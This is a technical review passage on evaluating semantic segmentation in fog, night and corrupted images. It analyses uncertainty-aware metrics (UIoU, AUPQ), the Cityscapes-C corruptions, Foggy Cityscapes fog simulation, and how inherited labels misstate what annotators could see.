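Suppose a model labels 10 clearly visible "person" pixels as "road" and correctly labels all 100 road pixels. The mistake counts as 10 false negatives for "person" and 10 false positives for "road", which lowers the road score to 100/110, or 0.91. If the model abstains on those 10 pixels instead, the "person" score is unchanged, because the false negatives become false invalids, but the road score rises to 1. Abstaining therefore raises the mean UIoU, even though any annotator could have recognized the people.

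A model can therefore gain by abstaining on valid pixels when it is probably wrong. Let U be the current UIoU of the class it would name, and q the probability that this class is right. If the label is right, abstaining takes one pixel out of the numerator. If it is wrong, abstaining takes one pixel out of the denominator, which changes the score by about U times as much. Abstaining pays on average if (1 − q)U > q, or

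q < U / (1 + U)

For a class with a UIoU of 0.70, marking a valid pixel as invalid gives a better expected score than guessing its class whenever the model has less than a 41 percent chance of guessing correctly.

Such behavior may be desirable in a car, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. The gains of 2 to 3 points on Dark Zurich don't prove that the models were less confident where humans were unsure, because some of the gain could come from the models abstaining on their own mistakes in valid regions. Oracle confidence is not the upper limit that Sakaridis and colleagues describe, because a confidence map that was also zero wherever the model mislabeled a valid pixel would score higher.

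The other weakness is that AUIoU depends on the size of the confidence values as well as their order. In the worked example, suppose the model gives every valid pixel a confidence of 0.6 and every invalid pixel 0.4. It separates the two groups perfectly, as the theorem requires. But at thresholds up to 0.4 it abstains on nothing and scores 0.72, between 0.4 and 0.6 it scores 0.93, and above 0.6 it abstains on everything and scores 0.30. Its AUIoU is

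0.4 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.93 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.59

With a constant confidence of 1, which carries no information about the invalid regions, the same labels would score 0.72.

This helps explain why constant confidence beat softmax on ACDC. If a model correctly labels a valid pixel with a softmax confidence of 0.8, it loses credit for that pixel at all thresholds above 0.8, a fifth of the range. Most pixels in ACDC are valid, so these losses add up. They are smaller at night, presumably because night images have more invalid pixels, where abstaining earns credit. The Dark Zurich results fit this explanation, since softmax confidence raised the score there at the best threshold. Softmax confidence may have been informative on ACDC too, but on a scale that is penalized by averaging over all thresholds.

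A developer could raise AUIoU by stretching the confidence values toward 0 and 1 without changing their order, but this would not make them any better at separating reliable predictions from unreliable ones. When two models have different AUIoU scores, reporting the UIoU at a threshold chosen on validation images would help show whether the models differ only in the scale of their confidence values.

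### The panoptic version in MUSES

Brödermann and colleagues extended the idea to panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects. Ordinary panoptic quality matches each predicted segment with a true segment of the same class if their IoU exceeds 0.5. It then divides the sum of the matched segments' IoUs by TP + ½FP + ½FN, where TP, FP and FN count segments instead of pixels.

The uncertainty-aware version, UPQ, requires two confidence maps, one for the class and one for the instance. It changes the predictions before the final score as follows:

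1. Where the model is unsure of the class, the pixel becomes a wildcard if the annotators marked it "difficult class". Otherwise it counts as a wrong prediction.
2. Where the model is sure of the class and right about it but unsure of the instance, the pixel becomes a wildcard if the annotators marked it difficult at either level. Otherwise it too counts as wrong.
3. The benchmark matches segments while ignoring the wildcards, then fills the wildcards in each matched segment with the true labels.
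4. A true segment that still has no match counts as found if wildcards cover more than half of it.

Brödermann and colleagues compute UPQ at every combination of 16 class thresholds and 16 instance thresholds, then average the 256 results to get the AUPQ. For Mask2Former, a more recent network than those in the ACDC table, the AUPQ was 46.9 percent with constant confidence, 44.3 percent with confidence derived from the network's own outputs, and 75.2 percent with oracle confidence. Constant confidence again scored higher than the network's own confidence.

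The oracle gain of 28 points is far larger than the gains of 3 to 4 points on ACDC as a whole. Most of the 28 points come from countable objects, whose score rises from 31.3 to 71.2 percent. The score for people rises from 34.0 to 71.8 and for motorcycles from 14.9 to 68.9, but for road only from 95.1 to 96.6. The matching rule is probably a major reason. Panoptic quality gives a small, distant pedestrian as much weight as a large one nearby, and under the fourth step the distant one can count as found even if the model detected no one. An AUPQ of 75 percent with oracle confidence therefore does not mean that the network finds most of the people in the images.

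Brödermann and colleagues limit their justification for the metric to camera-only models. Lidar may give a model information that the annotator lacked at stage 1, in which case there is no reason to excuse the model's uncertainty.

### Calibration error and risk-coverage curves

It is unclear how widely researchers have adopted AUIoU and AUPQ. Other segmentation work often evaluates confidence without an invalid mask, by comparing it with whether the model's predicted labels are right.

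Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct labels. If a model correctly labels 80 percent of the pixels to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, those pixels contribute no error. A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as the model answers a larger share of cases, starting with those where it is most confident. The area under the curve depends only on the order of the confidence values and is small if the mistakes have the lowest confidence.

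The class from the worked example shows how these measures can disagree. The model's labels are the same in every row of the table, and only its confidence differs.

| Confidence on valid / invalid pixels | AUIoU | Calibration error | Error rate on the 70 most confident pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 28% (chosen at random) |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 10% |
| 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.80 | 0 | 10% |
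| 1 / 0 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 10% |

The third row is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches the model's accuracy, which is 90 percent on valid pixels and 30 percent on invalid ones. Oracle confidence, in the last row, has the best AUIoU but a calibration error of 0.16. Its confidence is too high on the valid pixels, some of which the model gets wrong, and too low on the invalid ones, some of which the model gets right. The last three rows have the same risk-coverage curve because the order of the pixels is the same.

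The measures also differ in how they treat low confidence on a well-lit truck that the model is likely to misclassify. Low confidence improves calibration and the risk-coverage curve. UIoU counts abstaining as an error because a person would have recognized the truck, but penalizes it less than naming the wrong class. On a dark region that the model happens to classify correctly, UIoU gives the same credit whether the model answers or abstains, while the risk-coverage curve is better if the model is confident.

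Calibration error and risk-coverage curves need only class labels, so researchers can compute them on any segmentation benchmark, including those with inherited labels. *The Robust Semantic Segmentation UNCV2023 Challenge Results* (2023) describes a competition that judged confidence maps by calibration error and by how well they detected content unlike the training data. *U-SEG* (2026) uses calibration error and the area under the risk-coverage curve for both semantic and panoptic segmentation.

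*Semantic Prism* (2026) applies measures of this kind to ACDC's 406 validation images, using a model trained only on Cityscapes. It compares two ways of deriving confidence from the same predictions. Softmax confidence gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.890, so a randomly chosen wrong pixel has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct one about 89 percent of the time. The paper's own method raises this to 0.908. Softmax confidence can therefore rank pixels quite well even in bad weather, which supports the view that its poor AUIoU in 2021 was partly due to the scale of its values. This support is indirect because the ROC curve measures whether confidence is low where the model is wrong, while AUIoU also depends on whether it is low where a human could not tell the class.

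## Common corruptions of Cityscapes and the labels they keep

The common corruptions come from image classification, where each photograph has a single label. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption at five severities to ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They wanted a fixed test for classifiers that had never seen these corruptions in training. A dog is usually still recognizable in a blurred photograph because it fills much of the picture. In Cityscapes, every pixel has a label, including those of pedestrians only a few pixels wide, so assuming that the labels still fit after corruption is riskier.

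### What the software does to an image

The table shows the settings in YAMLE, a software library with an adapted copy of Hendrycks and Dietterich's code. The amounts in Cityscapes-C may differ somewhat, because Michaelis and colleagues modified the original code to accept images of any size.

| Group | Corruption | Effect | Severity 1 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | adds a random amount to every pixel | standard deviation 8% → 38% of the full range |
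| | shot | imitates the random arrival of light particles | 60 → 3 particles at a white pixel |
| | impulse | sets random color values to the minimum or maximum | 3% → 27% of values |
| Blur | defocus | spreads each point over a disk | radius 3 → 10 pixels |
| | frosted glass | swaps neighboring pixels | up to 1 → 4 pixels apart |
| | motion | smears the image along a line | 10 → 20 pixels |
| | zoom | averages the image with enlarged copies | enlarged by up to 10% → 30% |
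| Weather | snow | whitens the image and adds streaks | original keeps 80% → 55% of its weight |
| | frost | adds a stored picture of frost | frost has 40% → 75% weight |
| | fog | mixes in a random cloud pattern | scene keeps 40% → 25% of its contrast |
| | brightness | makes every pixel lighter | by 10% → 50% of the full range |
| Digital | contrast | pulls every pixel toward the average color | scene keeps 40% → 5% of its contrast |
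| | elastic | shifts and ripples the image | larger shifts at 1 and 2, finer ripples from 3 |
| | pixelate | shrinks the image and enlarges it again | to 60% → 25% of its width |
| | JPEG | compresses the file | quality 25 → 7 |

Fog is the weather corruption that differs most from its namesake. The software generates a random cloud pattern p with values between 0 and 1. In an image whose brightest value is 1, it replaces each pixel value x with

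x′ = (x + c·p) / (1 + c)

where c rises from 1.5 at severity 1 to 3 at severity 5. At severity 5, the new image is therefore one quarter street and three quarters cloud pattern. Distance does not appear in the formula. A truck just ahead and a pedestrian at the far end of the street both keep a quarter of their contrast, whereas real fog would hide the pedestrian and leave the truck fairly clear.

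For frost, the software picks one of several stored frost pictures, cuts out a random piece and adds it to the photograph. At severity 5, it adds 75 percent of the frost picture to 60 percent of the photograph and caps the sum at white. Where the frost is white, everything in the street with a value above about 106 out of 255 becomes the same white, and the original differences cannot be recovered from the image. The street remains visible where the frost picture is dark.

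The snow corruption makes the image paler and adds blurred random specks that look like falling flakes. It adds no snow to the ground, so the road and sidewalk stay bare. Real snow on the ground can hide the curb between them.

None of the 15 corruptions imitates night. "Brightness" only makes images lighter, and lowering the contrast makes them grayer, not darker. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention that Gaussian noise can occur in low light, but the software adds the noise to a daytime picture without darkening it. Agnihotri and colleagues nevertheless used brightness as the synthetic counterpart of ACDC's night images and found only a weak correlation. The 15 corruptions don't include rain either. The closest is spatter, one of the four extra corruptions for use during development, which puts drops of water or mud on the picture.

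### Kamann and Rother's benchmark

Kamann and Rother brought the corruptions to semantic segmentation in 2019. They generated almost 400,000 images from the validation sets of Cityscapes and two general collections, PASCAL VOC 2012 and ADE20K. Their 19 corruptions include 12 of the standard 15 and the four extra ones. They left out zoom blur, elastic distortion and pixelation, and added three effects of their own because they found the standard set unrealistic:

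- Intensity-dependent noise is stronger in dark parts of the image, as in real cameras. In their formula, a small disturbance changes a black pixel about twice as much as a white one.
- PSF blur imitates the imperfections of a lens (PSF stands for point-spread function, a description of how a lens spreads a point of light). It gets stronger toward the edges of the image.
- Geometric distortion bends the image outward like a barrel, as camera lenses do.

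The table shows the mIoU on Cityscapes in percent, averaged over the severities, for four of the 12 networks that Kamann and Rother tested. All these networks date from 2019 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

| Network | Clean | Fog | Snow | Frost | Brightness | Gaussian noise | PSF blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ with MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 47.4 | 13.7 | 17.3 | 51.7 | 6.4 | 70.5 |
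| DeepLabv3+ with Xception-71 | 78.6 | 64.1 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 68.0 | 14.9 | 76.4 |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | 34.4 | 8.4 | 16.2 | 60.4 | 11.0 | 76.9 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 67.9 | 12.4 | 32.6 | 75.9 | 5.5 | 80.3 |

Kamann and Rother compare networks by their degradation, defined as D = 1 − mIoU. Corruption degradation (CD) is a network's total degradation over the severity levels divided by that of a reference network, here MobileNet-V2. Relative corruption degradation (rCD) first subtracts each network's degradation on clean images, so it compares how much mIoU the networks lose under corruption. A score below 100 percent means the network does better than the reference.

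In fog, Xception-71 has a CD of 35.9/52.6, or 68 percent, and an rCD of 14.5/24.6, or 59 percent, so it scores higher than MobileNet-V2 and also loses fewer points. In snow, its CD is 94 percent and its rCD is 103 percent. It loses slightly more points than MobileNet-V2 and still scores higher only because it scored higher on clean images.

Kamann and Rother found that robustness mostly rises with clean performance among DeepLabv3+ networks that differ only in the backbone, the part that extracts features from the image. Xception-71 was the most robust backbone on all three datasets. Among networks of other designs, CD mostly improved with clean performance, but rCD got slightly worse. There were exceptions even within DeepLabv3+. In one, a module of the Xception-71 version was replaced with one that an automated search had optimized for clean images. The clean score rose from 78.6 to 78.8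 percent, but the score under Gaussian noise fell from 14.9 to 7.3 percent.

Newer results are similar. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) evaluates 76 segmentation models and measures each model's robustness by its lowest mIoU among the 15 corruptions at severity 3. The paper reports "some correlation" between this measure and clean performance in its analysis of ADE20K, but calls the correlation strong in its summary. Models with transformer backbones, a newer type of network, did clearly better than those with older convolutional ones, while the number of parameters mattered less. InternImage, one of the best models under corruption, still performed much worse than on clean images.

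### Cityscapes-C

Michaelis and colleagues published Cityscapes-C in the same year, along with corrupted versions of two other datasets. Cityscapes-C has 75 versions of each validation image, for a total of 37,500 test images. The main score, mean performance under corruption, averages the results over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, so severity 5 counts as much as severity 1.

Michaelis and colleagues scored detectors on Cityscapes by average precision (AP), which measures how well a detector finds objects and places boxes around them. Faster R-CNN fell from 36.4 on clean images to 12.2 on corrupted ones, keeping 33 percent of its performance. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs scored the same way, it kept 50 percent. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects. These are hard for a detector, but they are also the most likely to become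 unrecognizable to people.

Missing information cannot explain the whole loss, because retraining the detector recovered part of it. Michaelis and colleagues added copies of the training images with their textures replaced by those of paintings. After retraining, the detector's score on clean images barely changed, at 36.3, but its score on corrupted images rose from 12.2 to 17.2. The test images and labels were the same, so the images must have contained usable information that the original detector had missed. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining loss any detector could recover.

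Agnihotri and colleagues later used Cityscapes-C for semantic segmentation, scoring models against the Cityscapes class maps. This use depends more on inherited labels because every labeled pixel counts toward the score.

### Three premises behind an inherited label

A label drawn on the clean image is a fair standard for the corrupted image if three premises hold:

1. The scene has not changed.
2. Each pixel still shows the same point of the scene.
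3. Enough evidence remains in the image to determine the class.

An inherited label is scene-true if the scene and the pixel positions have not changed. To be image-supported as well, it needs enough evidence to remain in the image. All 15 corruptions leave the scene unchanged because the software edits a finished photograph, but they differ in how they affect the pixel positions and the evidence.

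#### Pixels that move

Elastic distortion moves parts of the image away from their labels. The software first shifts and skews the whole image, then displaces small regions by random amounts. If a pole 10 pixels wide moves 2 pixels to the right, a model that outlines it perfectly in the distorted image overlaps with 8 pixels of the old label, out of 12 that either covers, so its IoU is 0.67. For a car 200 pixels wide, the same shift gives an IoU of 0.98. Even a model that makes no mistakes therefore loses IoU, and it loses the most on thin objects such as poles, traffic signs and distant people.

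The remedy is to distort the label map in the same way. Kamann and Rother did this for barrel distortion, the only one of their 19 corruptions that bends the image. They took each new label from the nearest original pixel, because averaging two class numbers could produce the number of an unrelated class. With the labels moved correctly, Xception-71 still lost 7.6 points and GSCNN lost 38.2, so these losses reflect a real weakness of the networks.

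It is less clear what happens to the labels in Cityscapes-C. The corruption functions in YAMLE take and return only an image. The command shown on PyPI's *imagecorruptions imaug* page, which documents a variant of Michaelis and colleagues' software, likewise takes only an image, the type of corruption and the severity. Anyone who wanted to move the labels would have to do it separately. Agnihotri and colleagues included elastic distortion in their tests and don't mention moving the label maps. If they left the maps alone, their elastic scores include some error that no model could avoid.

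Zoom blur has a similar problem near the edges of the picture, because it averages the image with copies enlarged from the center. At severity 3, the largest enlargement is 20 percent, so a pole 500 pixels from the center leaves a smear from 500 to 600 pixels, while its label stays at 500. Frosted-glass blur also shifts parts of the image, but only by a few pixels.

#### Evidence that disappears

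Noise, blur, pixelation and loss of contrast leave the labels in place but remove the evidence for them. How much they remove depends on the size of the object. Gaussian noise at severity 5 has a standard deviation of 0.38 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). An observer can partly cancel it by averaging over neighboring pixels, which divides the noise by the square root of their number. Over a patch of 400 pixels it shrinks to about 0.02, so a coat that is 0.1 darker than the wall behind it still stands out. Over 4 pixels the noise is still 0.19, and a distant person of that size and contrast disappears. (The calculation ignores the cutoff at black and white.)

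Pixelation at severity 5 reduces a pedestrian 8 pixels wide to two blocks. Blur has a similar effect. Kamann and Rother report that blur increased errors especially on distant objects, and that the networks overlooked people or confused them with riders. They count all of these as network errors, though a human viewer might not have recognized the objects in strongly blurred images either.

Contrast loss is a borderline case because how well the image supports its labels depends on the observer. At severity 5, the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image shrink to about 13, and the picture looks almost uniformly gray on a screen. Much of the evidence is still there, because a network or a person with image-editing software can stretch those levels again. But two surfaces that originally differed by only a few levels usually have the same value once the file has been saved, and nothing can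 separate them again.

The fog in this set leaves everything with at least a quarter of its contrast, so it obscures distant objects less than one might expect from its name. At moderate severities, it probably rarely hides a pedestrian the way the earlier example describes. Frost and snow are more likely to do so, because an opaque patch of frost or a thick streak of snow can cover a small object completely.

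Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by a reference network's because corruptions differ in difficulty, and they remark that fog often obscures an object's class more than brightness does. This does not solve the problem, because the division treats a pixel whose class nobody could recognize like one that is only difficult. Suppose a model has a degradation of 0.5 and the reference 0.6, which gives a CD of 83 percent. If 0.3 of each came from unrecognizable objects, the ratio for the rest would be 0.2/0.3, or 67 percent, so including those objects makes the two models look more alike than they are.

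### Severity as an unofficial safeguard

Researchers can avoid many unrecognizable images by leaving out the highest severities. Agnihotri and colleagues tested only severity 3 because they considered severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong for the task. They attribute this judgement to Michaelis and colleagues, whose evidence is model performance. Kamann and Rother averaged only the first three severities for noise, explaining that noise had a substantial impact on the networks.

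Neither choice is based on what people can see. A very low score at severity 5 could mean that the image no longer contains enough information to label it, or that the model fails on an image any driver could interpret. In the second case, leaving out severity 5 removes images that a robustness test should contain. Severity 3 may still be too strong for small objects, and using it doesn't correct labels that no longer line up with the image.

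The same severity number doesn't always mean the same amount of damage. Kamann and Rother measured the signal-to-noise ratio of their noisy images, which falls as the noise gets stronger relative to the picture.

| Gaussian noise at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 13.2 | 9.9 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 18.6 | 15.5 | 12.4 | 9.8 | 7.3 |

By this measure, severity 3 on Cityscapes is slightly noisier than severity 5 on PASCAL VOC. This may be because Cityscapes images are darker, which would leave less signal for the same noise. A severity that is reasonable for one dataset may be too strong for another.

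Severities aren't comparable across corruptions either. Michaelis and colleagues measured how much each corruption changed the pixel values of PASCAL VOC images, and found that detectors tended to do slightly better under the corruptions with larger changes (a correlation of 0.45). Fog and brightness change every pixel but preserve local shapes, while impulse noise changes few pixels but makes detection much worse. How much a corruption changes an image is therefore a poor guide to how hard the image is for a model, and perhaps for a person.

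### Tests with people

Showing corrupted images to people would test directly whether enough evidence remains. Hendrycks and Dietterich assert that snow, blur and pixelation don't confuse people, and cite experiments that compare people with networks. In one, Dodge and Karam found that people recognized noisy and blurry images better than networks did, even after the networks had been trained on such images. Michaelis and colleagues cite a study by Geirhos and colleagues in which networks' performance fell much faster than people's as the distortion increased. These results make it likely that much of the drop in performance on corrupted images is due to the networks rather than to missing evidence, though they don't show that people can still recognize everything in the images.

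*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) bases a requirement for image classifiers on human performance. The researchers measured how well people classify altered images and determined the range of changes that does not affect their performance. A classifier should work reliably throughout that range, which includes clearly visible changes as well as imperceptible ones. The paper compares this approach with ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, two standard sets of corrupted images, and calls the range of changes in such benchmarks arbitrary. Its criterion would replace a level such as "severity 3" with a limit for each kind of change, based on data from human observers.

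*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) replaces the fixed severities with a continuous range of visible change. It finds a larger gap between people and networks than earlier work had, especially for blur. It also warns that covering only part of the range can bias the result, which is another reason to be cautious about testing at severity 3 alone. Some corruptions affected people in similar ways, so researchers could test people on one of them and apply the result to the others, making human tests cheaper.

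Both papers deal with recognizing what an image shows, not with labeling its pixels. A person who can tell that a blurred photograph shows a street may be unable to find the pedestrian at the end of it, so we cannot infer from their results what share of the labeled pixels in Cityscapes-C a person could still classify.

The two-step protocol of ACDC would work well for measuring this share. An annotator would first label the corrupted image and then compare the draft with the clean one. Unlike a reference image from another day, the clean original shows the same pedestrians and cars, and for most corruptions it lines up with the corrupted image pixel for pixel. The main obstacle is annotation time. At an hour and a half per image, as for Cityscapes' fine labels, all 37,500 images would take more than 56,000 hours, while a sample of 50 images under each of the 15 corruptions at severity 3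 would take about 1,100.

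## Fog, rain and night simulated on clear images

The fog corruption in Cityscapes-C reduces the contrast of every object by the same factor, whether it is near or far. More realistic simulations take distance into account, so the far end of a street disappears first. Both keep the labels of the clear image, but the more realistic simulations follow a physical formula, which we can use to estimate which labeled regions are no longer recognizable in the foggy image.

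### The fog model

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away before it reaches the camera, and they scatter daylight from the surroundings into the camera. The standard model combines the two effects:

I = R · t + L · (1 − t)

R is the brightness of a pixel in clear weather and I its brightness in fog. L is the brightness of the fog itself, or atmospheric light. The transmittance t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. In uniform fog it falls exponentially with the distance ℓ:

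t = exp(−βℓ)

The attenuation coefficient β describes how dense the fog is. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 5 percent, and since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996,

visibility = 2.996 / β

By definition, fog reduces visibility to less than 1 km, so β is at least 0.003 per meter.

In the model, the fog is equally dense everywhere and L is constant across the image. Sakaridis and colleagues note that a constant L is generally realistic only by day. At night, streetlights and headlights make the fog brighter in some places than in others.

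Suppose β is 0.02 per meter, which gives a visibility of 150 m. A pedestrian's coat is 50 gray levels darker than the wall directly behind her, on a scale of 256 levels. The fog adds the same brightness to the coat and the wall, so only the factor t affects the contrast between them.

| Distance | Transmittance | Remaining contrast (gray levels) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.37 | 18 |
| 100 m | 0.14 | 7 |
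| 150 m | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 200 m | 0.018 | 0.9 |

At 200 m, the contrast is less than one gray level, and an ordinary image file stores only whole levels. Nobody could see the pedestrian in the picture, but she is still labeled "person".

### The Foggy Cityscapes pipeline

To apply the formula, Sakaridis and colleagues needed the distance of every pixel. Cityscapes has a second image of each street, taken by a camera slightly to the right of the first. Nearby objects shift more between the two images than distant ones, and a matching program converts the shift into depth. The resulting depth map has large holes and many errors, so the pipeline repairs it before adding fog:

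1. It computes the depth and discards values at pixels whose colors don't match between the two images.
2. It divides the image into about 2,000 superpixels, which are small patches of similar color. If at least 60 percent of a patch has depth values, it fits a plane to them. Other patches get the plane of a patch that is close by and similar in color. The planes fill the holes and replace values that are off by more than 50 m.
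3. It converts depth, measured straight ahead from the camera, into distance along the line of sight, which is longer toward the edges of the picture.
4. It computes the transmittance at each pixel.
5. It smooths the transmittance map with a guided filter, which uses the clear image to keep the edges of objects sharp.

The program then takes L from a bright pixel of the clear image and applies the fog formula. It leaves the label map unchanged.

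Sakaridis and colleagues made five versions, each with a different fog density. The last column of the table gives the distance at which a contrast of 50 gray levels shrinks to one gray level.

| β per meter | Visibility | Transmittance at 50 m | Transmittance at 100 m | 50 levels shrink to one at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 0.78 | 0.61 | 782 m |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 0.61 | 0.37 | 391 m |
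| 0.02 | 150 m | 0.37 | 0.14 | 196 m |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 0.22 | 0.05 | 130 m |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 0.05 | 0.002 | 65 m |

Inherited labels should therefore cause few problems in the lightest fog, but in the densest they include many objects that nobody could see.

Fog looks wrong on a sunny street with sharp shadows, so Sakaridis and colleagues selected a refined set of images in which the sky was overcast and L came from a pixel labeled as sky. Of the 3,475 finely labeled training and validation images, 550 met both conditions. Only 52 of these are validation images, so the refined set is small for testing.

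### Training on simulated fog and testing on real fog

Sakaridis and colleagues built Foggy Cityscapes mainly for training. They took networks already trained on clear Cityscapes images, trained them further on the 498 refined training images, and tested them on Foggy Driving, a set of 101 real photographs. They took 51 of the photographs around Zurich with a cell phone and found the other 50 on the web. Annotators labeled 33 finely and 68 coarsely.

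RefineNet's mIoU on Foggy Driving rose from 44.3 to 46.3 percent. It reached 49.7 percent when the researchers added 20,000 more foggy images, using a network's predictions on the clear versions as labels. They argue that because both versions show the same scene, "recognition results should also be the same for both images ideally". This is a reasonable aim for training. The label of a hidden pedestrian may teach a network to use context, though it may also teach it to predict objects without evidence. In a test, the same label lowers the score of a network that doesn't guess what the fog hides.

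The same research group treated hidden objects differently in real fog. Dai, Sakaridis and colleagues (2019), in *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data*, describe Foggy Zurich, a collection of 3,808 real images, 40 of which show dense fog and have fine labels. The annotators marked regions as void where fog made the class uncertain. In the 40 images, 66.1 million of about 83 million pixels are labeled, so roughly 20 percent are excluded from scoring, including objects outside the 19 classes. In a simulated image of equally dense fog, the hidden regions would be scored, so a difference between a model's scores on simulated and real fog can come partly from the labels.

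### Errors in the depth map

If an object's distance is wrong, the simulation puts the wrong amount of fog in front of it. At β = 0.02, placing an object 10 m too far away lowers its transmittance by 18 percent, and 50 m too far lowers it by 63 percent. The repair step can leave errors of up to 50 m. If a nearby pole gets the depth of the building behind it, it fades into the fog although a driver would see it clearly. A distant car that is placed too close remains too visible.

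The guided filter can also add errors, because it transfers edges from the clear image to the transmittance map, including edges unrelated to distance. A pattern on a flat wall can then appear as patches of thicker and thinner fog.

Sakaridis and colleagues tested how much the repairs matter by training another network, Dilation10, on three versions of the fog. All three improved on the mIoU of 34.9 percent that the network scored on Foggy Driving without any foggy training images. It scored 37.8 percent with the full pipeline and 36.8 without the guided filter. It scored 36.2 when the fog was made without the filter and with a simpler repair that filled each hole from the nearest known depth.

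Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, avoided depth errors by using Synscapes, a set of 25,000 computer-generated street scenes with exact depth. They added fog with the same formula and the same five densities, and kept the labels. The fog in their dataset, Foggy Synscapes, can still look bluish when the sky is cloudless, because the program may take L from a blue pixel.

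The table shows RefineNet's mIoU on real fog in percent after further training on each dataset.

| Further training on | Foggy Driving | Foggy Zurich (dense fog) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 44.3 | 34.6 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, 498 images | 46.1 | 36.9 |
| Foggy Synscapes, 498 images | 48.6 | 42.7 |
| Foggy Synscapes, 24,500 images | 48.4 | 40.3 |

Hahner and colleagues attribute the advantage of Foggy Synscapes to the quality of its fog, because 498 images were enough to produce that advantage. But the streets also differ, and the comparison doesn't include a network trained further on clear Synscapes images, which would separate the effect of the fog from that of the streets.

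The IoU for people on Foggy Driving fell from 60.9 to 55.5 percent with 498 images from Foggy Synscapes and to 49.8 percent with all of them. The rendered people may look too different from real ones. Labels of pedestrians hidden by fog are probably not the reason, since these experiments used the lightest fog, with a visibility of 600 m.

### Fog shaped by the labels

Sakaridis, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data*, tried to improve the edges in the fog by using the Cityscapes labels. Their version is called Foggy Cityscapes-DBF, after its dual-reference cross-bilateral filter. The filter replaces the transmittance at a pixel p with a weighted average over the pixels q around it. The weight of each q is

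closeness × (same label + 5 × color similarity)

"Closeness" and "color similarity" lie between 0 and 1. Closeness falls as the pixels get farther apart, and color similarity falls as their colors differ more. "Same label" is 1 if the pixels share a label and 0 otherwise. Each car and each person has its own label value, so the fog can change abruptly between two adjacent cars.

A network might therefore be able to infer the correct labels from the fog. If the transmittance changes by Δt at an outline, the brightness changes by Δt · (L − R), even when the object and its background have the same color. This follows from the fog formula, not from an experiment. Suppose a pedestrian is 100 m away and the wall behind her is 110 m away. Both have a gray value R of 60, L is 200, and β is 0.02. The transmittance is then 0.135 for the pedestrian and 0.111 for the wall, which makes her about 3.4 gray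 levels darker than the wall in the foggy image.

Real fog would produce the same difference, so the difference doesn't by itself leak the label. A leak occurs where the fog changes at the annotator's line instead of the object's edge. Sakaridis and colleagues acknowledge that hand-drawn outlines are not accurate to the pixel. If an outline runs two pixels outside a pedestrian's shoulder, the fog may change there too, and a network could learn to copy the annotator's mistake. Errors in the depth map could also create a visible line between two labeled regions that are at the same distance. The color term limits these effects because its weight is up to five times that of the label term.

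The leak is unlikely to reveal hidden pedestrians. For a pedestrian at 200 m and a wall at 210 m, the same calculation gives a difference of less than half a gray level. Unless the depth map is badly wrong, the cue fades with the object, so it mainly affects outlines at short and medium distances.

The results on real fog show no sign of a serious leak. After training on either type of fog, RefineNet scored 46.3 percent on Foggy Driving. On Foggy Zurich, it scored 36.3 percent with the DBF version and 35.7 percent with the original. If the network had learned to depend on label outlines in the fog, it should have done worse on real photographs, which don't have them. But these results don't rule out a leak that would raise scores in tests on the simulated images themselves. The original Foggy Cityscapes is safer for testing because its fog doesn't depend on the labels.

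### Deriving an invalid mask

Foggy Cityscapes has no invalid mask, but the fog formula makes it possible to estimate one. This is a derivation, not a published part of the dataset. Let C be the contrast between an object and its surroundings in the clear image, and τ the smallest contrast at which a person can recognize something. The mask J is then 1 where

C · t < τ

and 0 elsewhere. In uniform fog, an object becomes invalid beyond the distance ln(C/τ)/β. Suppose τ is 4 gray levels and β is 0.02, so that visibility is 150 m.

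| Contrast in the clear image | Invalid beyond |
|---|---|
| 150 levels, such as a white van against a dark hedge | 181 m |
| 50 levels, such as the pedestrian's coat | 126 m |
| 20 levels, such as a gray coat against a gray wall | 80 m |

The simpler rule of marking everything beyond the visibility distance as invalid would penalize a model for missing the gray coat at 100 m but not for missing the van at 160 m.

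The mask should use the transmittance map that produced the fog, even where its depth values are wrong. If the program hides a nearby pole by mistake, the pole is invalid in that image. The rule would also handle silhouettes better if it measured contrast in the foggy image itself, because a pedestrian far in front of a wall looks darker than the fog behind her even if her coat matches the wall.

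Contrast alone doesn't determine whether a person can recognize an object's class. A faint shape may be visible but not identifiable, and people can recognize a large building at lower contrast than a small traffic sign. The sky needs a separate rule because its transmittance is practically zero in any fog, yet people often recognize it from its position.

To calibrate τ, annotators could label a sample of images using ACDC's two-step protocol. At ACDC's average of 3.3 hours per image, labeling the 52 refined validation images would take about 172 hours for each fog density. Researchers could then choose the τ that best reproduces the annotators' masks, apply it to the remaining images, and compute UIoU or a separate score for valid pixels.

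Sakaridis and colleagues have already used the distance map in scoring, by dividing the pixels of the validation images into distance ranges and computing the mIoU for each. Training on fog improved the mIoU at every distance, with the largest gains beyond 50 m. Pixels more than 400 m away were mostly sky, which looks much the same with or without fog. Scores by distance show where a model fails, but not whether a person would also fail there.

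### Sensor noise in simulated and real fog

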